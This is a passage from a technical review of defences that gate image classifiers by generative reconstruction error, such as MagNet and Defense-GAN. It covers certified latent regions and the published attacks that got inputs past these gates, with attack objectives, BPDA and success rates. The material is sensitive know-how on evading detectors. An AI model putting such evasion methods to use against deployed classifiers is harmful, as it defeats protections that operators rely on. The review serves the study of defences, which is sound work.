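*Beyond Penalization* (2026) shows the same dependence on the size of the change in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from recorded behaviour. It uses the reconstruction error of a diffusion model to find unusual actions, with the threshold set at the 99th percentile of the errors on normal data. The AUC rose with the amount of noise in the artificial unusual actions and reached 1.0 at the largest noise setting.

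### What a threshold fitted to normal images does not control

Meng and Chen deliberately used only normal images, because training a detector on attacks requires knowing in advance what attacks look like. They point to an earlier detector that rejected many normal images when trained on slight attacks and missed slight attacks when trained on strong ones. A threshold fitted to normal images avoids this problem. It also keeps the false rejection rate on new images of the same kind near the chosen level, and results on quantiles can make this precise.

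The share of harmful inputs that pass depends on their reconstruction errors, and the fit used no harmful inputs. A detector with a false rejection rate of 0.1% might therefore stop every attack of one type and none of another. Testing it on known attacks gives figures for those attacks only.

Fitting an error threshold does not involve the classifier either. If the generator is poor, ordinary images have large errors, so the rule sets a high threshold and accepts more inputs. In the two-dimensional example, if ordinary inputs had errors of up to 0.5, the rule would have set the same tolerance of 0.5 that admitted inputs of class B.

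Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, show how much the generator matters. Their generator takes a class as well as a latent code. They search for the generated image closest to x in the class the classifier chose, which takes around 300 gradient steps for a digit. If an attacker has changed a 6 so that the classifier reads it as a 7, the search can only produce 7s, so the reconstruction error should be large.

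Wang and colleagues scored each detector by the part of the area under the ROC curve where the false rejection rate is below 20%. The maximum is 0.2, and guessing gives 0.02. On MNIST the reconstruction error scored between 0.152 and 0.161, depending on the attack. On CIFAR-10 it scored between 0.018 and 0.025, about the same as guessing. They attribute the difference to how well their generator reconstructs clean images. It reconstructs digits accurately but photographs badly, even unattacked ones, and that error hides the attacker's small change. The discriminator of the same GAN, which needs only one forward pass, scored between 0.182 and 0.190 on CIFAR-10. Its output is a probability, however, so it cannot serve as a tolerance.

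### Unfamiliar inputs with small errors

Even without an attacker, an input unlike the training data can have a low reconstruction error. Researchers studying out-of-distribution detection have found many cases in which a generative model reconstructs unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones, or better.

In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) examine diffusion models, which add noise to an image and remove it again. They compared detectors on 12 pairs of datasets, training a model on one dataset in each pair and using the other as the unfamiliar one. The table shows the AUC of their method and of DDPM-OOD, an earlier detector that uses reconstruction error. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

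| Training data | Unfamiliar data | DDPM-OOD | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.544 |
| Average of all 12 pairs | | 0.817 | 0.897 |

An AUC below 0.5, as for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, means that the unfamiliar images tend to have the smaller errors. Javid and colleagues prove that this can happen even with an ideal denoiser, so better training would not remove the problem. They write the average error on unfamiliar data minus the average error on familiar data as the sum of two terms. The first measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is never negative. The second measures how much harder the unfamiliar data are to denoise, and it is negative if they are easier. If it is negative and larger in size than the first, the unfamiliar data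 have the smaller average error.

In their simplest example, familiar data lie on two parallel sheets, say at heights 1 and −1, and unfamiliar data lie halfway between them at height 0. If the noise is heavy, the denoiser cannot determine which sheet a noisy point came from, so its best guess is the average, close to height 0. It then reconstructs familiar points with an error of about 1 and unfamiliar points almost exactly. With less noise, the denoiser can identify the right sheet, and familiar points have the smaller errors, as expected.

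Their remedy is to also measure how strongly the network's internal features react to small changes in the noisy image. In the two-sheet example, the denoiser's sensitivity still shows the uncertainty between the sheets where the reconstruction error is misleading. Like MagNet's divergence, this sensitivity is not a distance. It also helped little on CIFAR-100 against CelebA, where DUO reached only 0.544.

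Large image generators have similar trouble with textures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet-1K's everyday photographs. The model often accurately reconstructed noisy close-ups of textures, although its training set did not include them. Used as a detection score, the diffusion loss failed badly on these textures but did reasonably well on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs.

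Autoencoders with short codes can fail in the same way. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, trained one on the digits 4, 5 and 7 and used the other digits as unfamiliar inputs. The digit 8 had a large reconstruction error, but the digit 1 had a small one. They attribute this to the shape of the autoencoder's range, because training rewards accurate reconstruction of 4s, 5s and 7s but does not penalise a range that also fills the space between them, where some 1s apparently lie. With a code of two numbers, the AUC over all unfamiliar digits was 0.866.

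Blurred photographs produced a more extreme failure. A variational autoencoder trained on sharp images could not reproduce fine detail, which blurring removes. Its PSNR was 27.59 dB on sharp images and 37.01 dB on the most strongly blurred ones, so its root-mean-square error fell from 0.042 to 0.014 of the pixel range. The average AUC over seven blur settings was 0.133, so a gate using this error would have rejected sharp photographs before blurred ones. A plain autoencoder reconstructed both sharp and blurred images at about 63 dB. Its average AUC was 0.504 over 16 kinds and strengths of damage, including rain and underwater haze.

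*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that linear autoencoders can reconstruct inputs arbitrarily far from the training data with zero error. A linear autoencoder projects every input onto an infinite plane through the data. If all the training points lie on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 1), the autoencoder returns (1000, 1000) unchanged because that point is on the same line. ReLU networks can behave similarly, because far enough from the data no more units switch on or off and the network becomes linear. Pixel values are bounded, so an image cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, but image autoencoders have a version of the same problem.

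Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded a grid of codes and measured how well the autoencoder reconstructed each decoded image. One image shared a few strokes with the training digits but did not resemble any of them. Its loss was 0.014, while the best-reconstructed normal digit had a loss of 8.47. They define the loss as a mean over pixels, but with pixel values from 0 to 1 a mean squared error cannot exceed 1. The figures are probably sums, in which case the distances between the images and their reconstructions are about 0.12 and 2.9. An autoencoder trained on 0s and 1s gave a similar result with an image that mixed the two digits.

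These failures appeared in only some runs, depending on the random starting weights and the choice of normal digits. Sometimes a region of low error disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Normal images alone cannot show whether a trained autoencoder has such regions. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for them, using gradient-based optimisation if the code has too many dimensions for a grid search. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, warns against reading the reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

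These cases are less damaging for certificates than for anomaly detection. The decoder produced the strange image that Bouman and Heskes found, so the image's distance to the decoder's range is exactly zero, and a certificate over a region that contains its code would cover it. The small reconstruction error misleads only someone who takes it as a sign that the image is ordinary or untampered.

Most remedies try to keep unfamiliar inputs out of the range or to tie the error to how common an input is. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) calls the problem outlier reconstruction and trains the autoencoder to learn the distribution of the training data, so that rarer inputs have larger errors. Bouman and Heskes review older remedies. One adds a memory of normal examples to the autoencoder, which limits the problem but makes ordinary reconstructions much worse. Others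 check whether the latent code is common, which they doubt is reliable because abnormal inputs can have codes close to those of normal data.

Yamaç and colleagues train with slightly damaged copies of normal images. One part of the training loss pulls the reconstruction of a damaged copy towards the clean original, and another pushes it away from the damaged copy by a margin proportional to the damage. They then train a second autoencoder in the same way on the latent codes of the first. On the digits, a longer code alone raised the AUC from 0.866 to 0.893, and their full method reached 0.929. On the damaged photographs, the average AUC rose from 0.504 to 0.941, with good results for rain and underwater haze, which were not in the training set. Their mathematical guarantee covers only the kinds of damage sampled in training.

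The improvement made clean photographs harder to reconstruct. Their PSNR fell from 63.04 dB to 43.07 dB, so the root-mean-square error rose from 0.0007 to 0.007, and a gate would need a tolerance about ten times as large to accept them. Retraining also changes the decoder, so any certificate over the old decoder's outputs no longer applies and the verifier has to run again.

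## Classifying the reconstruction or the original input

Once a gate has accepted an input x, the system can give the classifier f either x or its reconstruction G(z*), where z* is the code the search found. This choice can change the label. In the two-dimensional example with tolerance 0.5, f assigns B to the accepted input (1.2, 0.4) and A to its reconstruction (1.2, 0).

MagNet and Defense-GAN classify the reconstruction to remove the attacker's changes. This also suits a latent-space certificate, which covers only generated inputs.

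### Checking the code

The certificate applies to G(z*) only if z* lies in the certified region, and a small reconstruction error does not show that it does. Suppose the verifier proved class A for codes from 1 to 3, but the generator G(z) = (z, 0) also accepts codes outside that interval. The input (−0.2, 0.1) then has the reconstruction (−0.2, 0), which is only 0.1 away. f assigns class B to this reconstruction without contradicting the certificate, because −0.2 is outside the interval. The gate therefore has to check that z* is in the certified region as well as that the error is small.

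This check is easy if the certified region is a box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each latent number. For a code of 64 numbers, the gate makes 128 comparisons. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) uses a verifier to prove that every output generated from such a box meets a requirement. The method finds candidate boxes by gradient search and enlarges them as long as the proof succeeds.

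Certified boxes can be small, though. In the road-image benchmark Ladner and colleagues describe, each problem confines all five inputs to small ranges, so a search over all codes could easily end outside those ranges, even for an image that the generator reproduces well.

If the certified region is a segment, as for the turning head, an unrestricted search will almost never end on it, so the gate can search only along the segment instead. For a box, the gate can move any out-of-range latent number back to the nearest limit. In both cases, it has to measure the error for the restricted code. For the input (0.8, 0.1), the unrestricted search ends at z = 0.8, outside the certified interval, with an error of 0.1. Moving z to 1 gives the reconstruction (1, 0) and an error of 0.22, which is still within the tolerance.

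The classifier also has to receive G(z*) exactly as the generator computed it. If the system first rounds the reconstruction to the 256 brightness levels of an image file, the classifier gets a slightly different image, which the certificate may not cover.

After these checks, the system could answer A without running the classifier, which assigns class A to every G(z) with z in the region. With one certified region per class, the answer depends only on which region contains the code the search finds. A certificate for f does not guarantee that the search ends in the right region.

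### The true class of the reconstruction

The certificate does not prove that x and its reconstruction have the same true class. Suppose an attacker moves the ordinary input (1.2, 0), whose true class is A, to (1.2, 0.4). Classifying the reconstruction undoes the attack. But if (1.2, 0.4) is an ordinary input whose true class is B, the system gives a wrong answer, even though the certificate for (1.2, 0) is correct. The code and the reconstruction error are the same in both cases, so a gate that measures only these cannot distinguish them.

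Reconstruction sometimes changes the class a classifier assigns to a real image. As described earlier, Defense-GAN's classifier mislabeled 30% of unattacked digits when the search used a single random start. Better searches fix most of these errors on digits, but faces are harder. In *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to label celebrity photographs as male or female. It was right on 97% of the originals but only 84% of their reconstructions.

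Newer defences have the same problem. *NAPPure* (2025) reports that most methods for cleaning attacked images now use diffusion models instead of GANs or variational autoencoders. *NADD* (2026) notes that the theorem behind this approach does not guarantee that the cleaned image keeps its original class, and that heavy noise increases classification errors.

*Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2021) shows how to prove that a reconstruction is stable. It derives a bound on how much an attacker must change an input to move its reconstruction by more than an allowed amount. The bound depends on the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder, which limit how much each network's output can change per unit of change in its input. Controlling these constants during training lets one choose the level of robustness in advance. A small attack then cannot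 move a clean photograph's reconstruction far, but the bound does not guarantee that this reconstruction shows the right class.

### Keeping the original

Classifying x itself avoids these losses because the classifier receives every detail of the input. For the faces above, this would raise accuracy on unattacked images from 84% to 97%. However, the certificate does not apply to x without a proof that the classifier's answer stays the same within the tolerance around the certified outputs. In the two-dimensional example, the answer changes within that tolerance.

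A system can also classify both the input and its reconstruction and reject the input if the answers differ, which is a strict version of MagNet's divergence test. It would reject (1.2, 0.4) but accept (1.2, 0.2), where f returns A for both. The designer then doesn't have to choose which answer to return, because the two match for every accepted input. The answer can still be wrong if people would assign the input to class B but f classifies it as A and its reconstruction is in the certified region for A.

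### MagNet's reformer

MagNet includes a component that Meng and Chen call the reformer, which replaces an input with its reconstruction. Ideally, it should leave the classifier's answers on normal images unchanged and move attacked images close to normal ones. Meng and Chen considered adding random noise instead, but noise alters both kinds of image indiscriminately. An autoencoder trained on normal images should barely change them and should move attacked images towards the images it has learned. Meng and Chen do not modify the classifier or retrain it on reconstructions.

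The reformer offers little protection against an attacker who knows it. The reformer and the classifier together form one larger network, which the attacker can target like any other. When Meng and Chen ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on this combined network, every attacked image fooled it.

They therefore proposed to keep the attacker guessing, much as a cipher depends on a secret key. They trained eight autoencoders with the same design, first separately for 3 passes through the data and then together for another 10. In the joint phase, the training loss was

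Σ MSE(x, ae_i(x)) − 0.2 · Σ MSE(ae_i(x), average of all eight reconstructions),

where MSE is the mean squared error. The first sum rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards autoencoders for differing from one another. For each test, the system picks one of the eight at random as the reformer.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy was almost zero when the attack was computed on the autoencoder in use, and above 90% when it was computed on any of the other seven. When the autoencoder was picked at random, accuracy was between 80.3% and 81.7%, about what one would expect if the attacker guesses it correctly one time in eight.

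Eight is very few keys. If the system picks a new autoencoder for every image, an attacker who submits the same image eight times has a 66% chance of meeting the matching autoencoder at least once. Meng and Chen assume that an attacker cannot feasibly make one image that fools all eight, but this experiment did not test that. The attacks used the lowest confidence setting, and the detectors were switched off because the attack could handle only one network at a time.

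Randomisation also adds to the work of certification. Each autoencoder's decoder has its own range, so a system that picks among eight autoencoders needs eight certificates.

### Training the classifier on reconstructions

Samangouei and colleagues train the Defense-GAN classifier either on the original images (Defense-GAN-Orig) or on their reconstructions (Defense-GAN-Rec). They argue that the two variants should perform equally if the GAN represents the data well, because the images and their reconstructions would then hardly differ.

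On unattacked images, the accuracy gap between classifiers trained on originals and on reconstructions depends on the quality of the search. With 100 steps from one random start, the classifier trained on originals got 64.4% of the digits right, 6 points less than the one trained on reconstructions. With 20 starts, the gap was about 2 points. The gap was larger for clothing, where accuracy with five starts was 92.6% for the classifier trained on reconstructions and 67.3% for the one trained on originals. A likely reason is that training only on originals doesn't expose a classifier to the flaws that the search introduces.

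Under black-box attacks on digit images, the variants were within one percentage point of each other. On attacked clothing images, the classifier trained on originals was sometimes better, by up to 8 points. So training on reconstructions is not always better, though it clearly helps when reconstructions are poor. Training on reconstructions also produces a different classifier, and the verifier has to certify the one that will run.

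### Invert-and-Classify

Ilyas and colleagues combine the gate and the reformer in a procedure called Invert-and-Classify:

1. Run gradient descent on the latent code to minimise the Euclidean distance ||G(z) − x||, and call the resulting code z*.
2. If ||G(z*) − x|| is at least η, reject x as unnatural.
3. Otherwise, classify G(z*).

The threshold η plays the role of the tolerance τ, except that an error equal to η leads to rejection. The pseudocode for their implementation skips step 2, so their reported accuracies probably reflect only the reconstruction, not the gate.

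Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether a classifier is reliable on generated images by searching for pairs of codes whose images were almost the same but received different labels. Each image has 12,288 values on a scale from −1 to 1, and the Euclidean distance between the two images in a pair was meant to be at most about 1.6. Of the pairs that met this limit, 57% received different labels. After they retrained the classifier on such pairs, the share fell to 22%.

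A latent-space certificate would reduce it to zero for codes inside the certified region, which is the main benefit of combining a certificate with a reformer. When Ilyas and colleagues passed the pairs through the whole procedure, the labels no longer differed, because the search did not recover the original codes exactly. They did not want security to depend on this inaccuracy.

For ImageNet, where good generators were hard to train at the time, they replaced the generator with an untrained network and fitted its weights to each incoming image. This lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 71% to 52%. Under attacks that changed each value by up to 0.01, accuracy was 49%, compared with 5% for the unprotected classifier. As with pivotal tuning, a latent-space certificate cannot cover this version, because the generator changes with every image.

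### Choosing the class by inversion

A system can also classify x without a classifier, by searching for the closest image of each class and choosing the class whose image is closest to x. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) explains why one might want to do this. A classifier that runs on reconstructions is as easy to fool as before, and an attacker only needs to find an input whose reconstruction fools it.

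Their model has a separate variational autoencoder for each digit. For each autoencoder, it tries 8,000 random codes and improves the best with 50 steps of gradient descent. The score for a class combines the squared distance from x to the generated image with a penalty for unusual codes. As a softer form of rejection, the model adds a constant to every class's likelihood, so an image far from the ranges of all ten decoders gets nearly equal probabilities for all the digits.

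The model allows a simple robustness proof. Ignoring the penalty, let d_y be the distance from x to the range for the chosen class y, and let d_c be the distance to the range for another class c. Moving x by ε changes each distance by at most ε, so class y stays closest as long as

ε < (d_c − d_y) / 2.

Suppose the two-dimensional example also has a generator for class B, whose range is the segment from (1, 1) to (3, 1). The input (1.2, 0.4) is 0.4 from the range for A and 0.6 from the range for B. The nearer range determines the class, so the class is A, and no change to the input smaller than 0.1 can alter that. This method does not use the classifier f, which assigns B to this input.

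This proof requires a better search than a gate does. If the search overestimates d_y, the calculated limit is too small, but the guarantee still holds. If it overestimates d_c, the limit is too large and the guarantee can be false. Schott and colleagues assume that their search finds the global minimum. They argue that it comes very close in practice because the latent space is small and smooth and they sample it heavily. A strict proof would need a guaranteed lower bound on d_c.

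Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, use a single GAN that takes the class as an extra input. For each of the ten classes, they search from 10 random starts with 200 steps each, or 20,000 gradient steps per image. Like Schott and colleagues, they add a penalty for unlikely codes. Accuracy on unattacked digits was 97.50% with the penalty and 86.71% with distance alone. Distance alone probably did worse because a generator can produce odd versions of one digit that resemble another.

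### The accuracies claimed at the time

The table lists the accuracies the designers first published. Ranges cover several attacks or classifiers. For accuracies under attack, the last column lists what the attackers knew when they made the inputs.

| Defence and data | Classifier alone, no attack | With defence, no attack | With defence, under attack | What the attacker used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
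| MagNet, MNIST | 99.4% | 99.1% | 92.0–100% | The classifier |
| MagNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.6% | 86.8% | 76.3–100% | The classifier |
| MagNet, eight autoencoders, CIFAR-10 | 90.6% | 89.0% | 80.3–81.7% | The classifier and one autoencoder |
| Defense-GAN, MNIST | 96.2–99.7% | 98.6% (a separate classifier) | 91.6–98.9% | The whole system |
| Invert-and-Classify, CelebA | 97% | 84% | 65–82% | The classifier |
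| Conditional inversion, MNIST | none | 97.5% | 85.8–86.4% | The whole system |
| Conditional inversion, Fashion-MNIST | none | 84.5% | 36.9–41.8% | The whole system |

These figures are not directly comparable. Meng and Chen count an attacked image as handled correctly if MagNet either rejects it or classifies it correctly, but they count a rejected normal image as an error. MagNet can therefore score 99.9% on some attacked CIFAR-10 images and only 86.8% on normal ones.

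The attacks also differed in strength. In Meng and Chen's tests of the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, no pixel changed by more than 0.01, and the unprotected classifier still got 91.1% right. Samangouei and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3. A version of MagNet with their own encoder design scored between 46% and 76% in their black-box tests and between 2% and 19% in their white-box tests.

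Defense-GAN claimed the most impressive white-box results, but it was less robust on more complex images. On gender classification with CelebA faces, its accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner attack was between 74.7% and 82.1%. Conditional inversion looks much weaker in the table, but its figures may be more realistic. Alirezaei and Tasdizen point out that the input x appears directly in the distances that determine the class, so an attacker can compute a useful gradient.

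To get the exact gradient through Defense-GAN, an attacker has to trace it back through all 200 steps of the search. Samangouei and colleagues cited this difficulty as a strength, and in their tests accuracy rose with the number of steps. But the difficulty protects only against attackers who need the exact gradient, and later attackers managed with an approximation.

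## Attacks that got through the gates

Attackers have got images past MagNet, Defense-GAN and later defences by exploiting the tolerance, the classifier's behaviour on generated images, and the search for the closest generated image. The two-dimensional example allows all three kinds of attack. Its generator produces the points (z, 0), its gate has a tolerance of 0.5 in the Euclidean norm, and f assigns class A when x1 − 4·x2 > 0. Suppose the gate searches all codes, not only those between 1 and 3.

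- An attack on the tolerance uses an input that the generator cannot produce, such as (1.2, 0.4), which the gate accepts and f assigns to class B.
- An attack on the range uses an input that the generator can produce and the classifier gets wrong. An attacker moves the ordinary input (0.1, 0), of class A, to (−0.1, 0). The reconstruction error is zero, so a gate with any tolerance accepts it, and f assigns it class B.
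- An attack on the search allows for the search missing the closest point. If the search for (−0.1, 0) stops at z = 0.05, f receives (0.05, 0) and returns A, so the attack on the range fails by accident. An attacker who moves the input to (−0.3, 0) succeeds as long as the search ends less than 0.3 away.

### Passing MagNet's detectors

Meng and Chen claimed that MagNet withstands a grey-box attacker, who knows the classifier but not the parameters of the autoencoders. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked it on those terms. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own with MagNet's design, separate from the 16 on the defender's side. They then looked for a single image x' that would get past all 32, by minimising

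||x' − x||² + c · (classifier penalty) + d · (detector penalty).

The classifier penalty sums, over the 32 reformers, how far the attacker's chosen class is from winning by a small margin after reconstruction. The detector penalty sums how far each reconstruction error exceeds its threshold. A detector that already accepts x' adds nothing, so lowering its error further doesn't reduce the penalty. Carlini and Wagner also made their practice detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of ordinary images instead of 0.1%, which left some room for differences between the two sets of autoencoders.

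They attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset and picked a wrong class at random as the target for each.

| Data | Success without defence | Success against MagNet | Mean Euclidean change without defence | Mean Euclidean change against MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

With MagNet, the attacker has to change a digit 37% more and a photograph 50% more. The resulting Euclidean distance of 0.45 for a CIFAR-10 image is still only about 2 of the 256 brightness levels for each of the image's 3,072 values. Carlini and Wagner did not tune the attack, so smaller changes would probably work.

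Meng and Chen had assumed that one image could not feasibly fool eight autoencoders at once. In this attack, a single image fooled 32, and such images nearly always fooled the defender's autoencoder as well. Networks that learn the same task tend to make the same mistakes, a property called transferability, so picking one of several similar autoencoders at random does little to stop the attack.

The same paper includes an attack on APE-GAN, a defence that has no detector and instead uses a generator to clean images that may have been attacked. A white-box attack that treated the generator as part of the classifier succeeded every time, with mean changes of 2.17 on MNIST and 0.72 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.04 and 0.43 without the defence. Carlini and Wagner also found that cleaning made the attacker's change larger, since the attacked images were on average 4.3 from the originals and the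 cleaned ones 5.8. These distances seem to be on a different scale from the other figures.

### An attacker who does not know about MagNet

Even without any knowledge of MagNet, an attacker can get most images through by changing fewer pixels more strongly. Meng and Chen had tested the Carlini and Wagner attack with the Euclidean norm. That norm squares each pixel's change, so it favours many small changes over a few large ones. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, used the elastic-net attack, which minimises

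c · (classifier penalty) + ||x' − x||₂² + β · ||x' − x||₁.

With β = 0, this is the Carlini and Wagner attack. With a positive β, each step resets any pixel that has changed by β or less to its original value and shrinks the other changes by β. The attack therefore concentrates its changes on the pixels that matter most to the classifier.

Lu and colleagues computed the attacks on the unprotected classifier and then submitted the images to MagNet. Attacks using the Euclidean norm alone got at most 10% of the images through on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10. The elastic-net attack got 90% through on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. They also tried to strengthen MagNet, and the table gives the elastic-net attack's highest success rate against each version.

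| Version of MagNet | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 90.2% | 79.8% |
| With two divergence detectors | 55.6% | already in the default |
| With wider autoencoders (256 filters per layer) | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| With both | 66.3% | not tested |

The divergence detectors helped most, but they lowered accuracy on unattacked digits by 1.4 percentage points. They also brought the success rate of the purely Euclidean attack below 4%. The wider autoencoders reconstruct better but let more of these attacks through. This is consistent with the general problem that autoencoders with long codes can output many images that are not digits, although Lu and colleagues do not offer this explanation.

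These figures are the best over several settings, and an attacker without feedback from MagNet could not know which setting is best, although a confidence of 15 nearly always was. Lu and colleagues could not reproduce MagNet's published results and trained their own copy, so part of the 52% may come from a weaker MagNet. For MNIST, they report L1 distances smaller than the Euclidean distances of the same images, which is mathematically impossible, so the reported sizes of the changes are not useful for comparison.

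### Staying below Defense-GAN's threshold

Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, tested the detector that Samangouei and colleagues proposed for Defense-GAN. The Defense-GAN paper gives no threshold, so they set θ to 0.0536, the largest reconstruction error among the 9,713 test digits that the defended classifier got right. The gate therefore rejected none of those digits.

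The attacker does not know the defence's parameters, so they train an ordinary classifier on digits with random noise, compute changes that fool it, and test the altered digits on Defense-GAN. Since Defense-GAN's search starts from random codes and may give a different answer each time, an image counted as a success only if it fooled the system three times in a row. The attack succeeded on all 100 digits, with a mean Euclidean change of 3.23. The altered digits' reconstruction errors averaged 0.0157, and the largest was 0.0431, so the detector accepted every one.

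Hashemi and colleagues write the error as a sum of squares, but sums this small would put all real digits within 0.23 of the generator's range, which is not plausible. If the figures are instead means per pixel, the tolerance is 6.5 in the Euclidean norm and the attacked digits are at most 5.8 from the range. The tolerance is then twice the size of the change the attacker needed, so this gate could catch such a change only on a digit that was already more than 3.2 from the range.

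An earlier variant of the attack, in which the substitute learned to copy Defense-GAN's scores on noisy digits, worked less well. It succeeded on 12 of 15 images with a mean change of 4.00. Hashemi and colleagues suspect that the generator turned many different noisy copies into almost the same clean digit, so the scores hardly varied and the substitute had little to learn from.

MagNet and Defense-GAN both classify the reconstruction, so these attackers had to keep x' within the tolerance and also make the classifier wrong about the reconstruction of x'. If a gate passes x' itself to the classifier, the attacker still has to meet the tolerance but only needs the classifier to be wrong about x'.

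### Generated images that the classifier gets wrong

A misclassified image in the generator's range passes the gate at any tolerance. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found such images for Defense-GAN. They examined nine defences from one conference whose robustness to white-box attackers was claimed but not proved. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which keep an attacker from computing a useful direction in which to change the image but do not remove the images that would fool the defence. They broke six of the seven completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, in part.

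Their attack on the range searches over latent codes and minimises

||G(z) − x||² + c · (how far the classifier is from an error on G(z)).

The attack starts from the code of x's own reconstruction. Defense-GAN's search makes gradients hard to compute, but the attack's objective leaves out the search and runs the generator once per step, so its gradients are easy to compute. The attack succeeded on every digit, with a mean change of 0.0027 per pixel, compared with 0.0019 for the classifier without a defence.

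Those two numbers are Euclidean distances divided by 784, the number of pixels, so the distances are about 2.1 and 1.5. Treating the numbers as root-mean-square errors would give distances 28 times too small.

A perfect projection returns such an image unchanged, so its reconstruction error is exactly zero and the gate accepts it at any tolerance. A better search only makes the gate more likely to accept it.

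Ilyas and colleagues reached the same conclusion by searching for pairs of generated images that are close together but receive different labels. They used the triangle inequality to limit the distance between the two images, based on the gate's threshold η and the size of the attacker's change. In a 2019 revision of their paper, they claim that this attack cuts the accuracy of Invert-and-Classify to 0%. However, the defence's actual search had undone the effect of such pairs on faces, so the 0% probably holds only for an exact search.

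They also trained on the pairs, alternating this with ordinary adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images. The resulting MNIST classifier correctly labeled 96.3% of digits under white-box attacks with Euclidean changes of up to 1.5, compared with 91.9% for TRADES, the best earlier method in the comparison. When the limit rose to 2.5, accuracy fell to 69.6% for TRADES but only to 95.2% for their classifier. Athalye and colleagues list an attack success rate that barely rises with the allowed change as one sign of obfuscated gradients, so the 95.2% figure needs testing with a stronger attack before anyone relies on it.

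### Why the search blocked the attack, and what replaced it

The images that Athalye and colleagues found did not fool the actual Defense-GAN. Even when the input is exactly G(z), Defense-GAN's search ends on a different code, so the classifier receives a slightly different image. The attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, so the image it finds lies just across the boundary between two classes. A small shift can move it back across, as happened to (−0.1, 0) in the example.

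The white-box attack that Samangouei and colleagues had used fooled the most vulnerable classifier on 30% of digits and the strongest on fewer than 5%, even with no limit on how much it could change the image. A working attack should reach 100% without a limit, because an attacker could replace a 3 with a picture of an 8. Athalye and colleagues took the low rates as evidence that the attack was failing, not that the defence was strong.

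Their second attack uses backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but computes the gradient as if the reconstruction step returned its input unchanged. If g is the reconstruction step and g(x) is close to x, the attacker can use the gradient of f at g(x) in place of the gradient of the whole system at x.

PixelDefend replaces an image with a nearby one that is more probable under a generative model that predicts pixels one after another. BPDA cut PixelDefend's claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46% to 9% under changes of up to 0.031 per value. It was less effective against Defense-GAN, leaving 55% accuracy on digits, and it needed changes of up to 0.0051 per pixel on the same scale, or a Euclidean distance of 4.0.

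Athalye and colleagues do not analyse why the rate was so low, but part of the reason may be geometric. Where the range is a flat piece with k dimensions, moving x moves its projection only by the component of the movement that lies along the piece. If the attacker's direction were random, that component would have on average k/n of the movement's squared length, or 2.6% for a generator with k = 20 latent numbers and n = 784 pixels. Real gradients are not random, so the share may well be larger. But an attacker who treats the projection as if it returned x unchanged still uses much of the allowed change in directions that the projection removes.

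### Allowing for the search's errors

Ilyas and colleagues closed the gap in their 2019 revision by returning to latent codes and allowing for error in Defense-GAN's search. They look for a code z such that G(z) is within a fixed distance of x and the classifier, on average, gets G(z) wrong after they add random noise. The noise stands in for the difference between G(z) and the reconstruction Defense-GAN finds. An image that is still misclassified with the noise lies well inside the wrong class, so a slightly inaccurate reconstruction is misclassified too.

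Ilyas and colleagues kept the limit of 0.0051 per pixel and attacked all 10,000 MNIST test digits. Accuracy fell to 3% when Defense-GAN used the settings of Athalye and colleagues (20,000 steps from each of 20 starts) and to 5% with the original settings (200 steps from each of 10 starts). The shorter search varies more from run to run, so Ilyas and colleagues tried six noise levels for each image when attacking it. Neither setting helps the defender much, because the longer search preserves the attacker's image and the shorter one adds variation that the attacker can average out.

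Converted to Euclidean distances, the MNIST attacks compare as follows.

| Attack | What the attacker used | Change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner on MagNet | The classifier and their own autoencoders | 2.25 on average | 99% |
| Athalye and colleagues, exact projection assumed | The whole system | 2.1 on average | 100% |
| Athalye and colleagues, BPDA on Defense-GAN | The whole system | up to 4.0 | 45% |
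| Hashemi and colleagues on Defense-GAN | A substitute and answers from the system | 3.23 on average | 100% of 100 digits |
| Ilyas and colleagues on Defense-GAN | The whole system | up to 4.0 | 95–97% |

An unprotected MNIST classifier fails at average changes of about 1.5, so Defense-GAN did force attackers to make larger changes. A change of 4.0 is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.14, which is visible but rarely hides the digit.

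### Evading detectors in general

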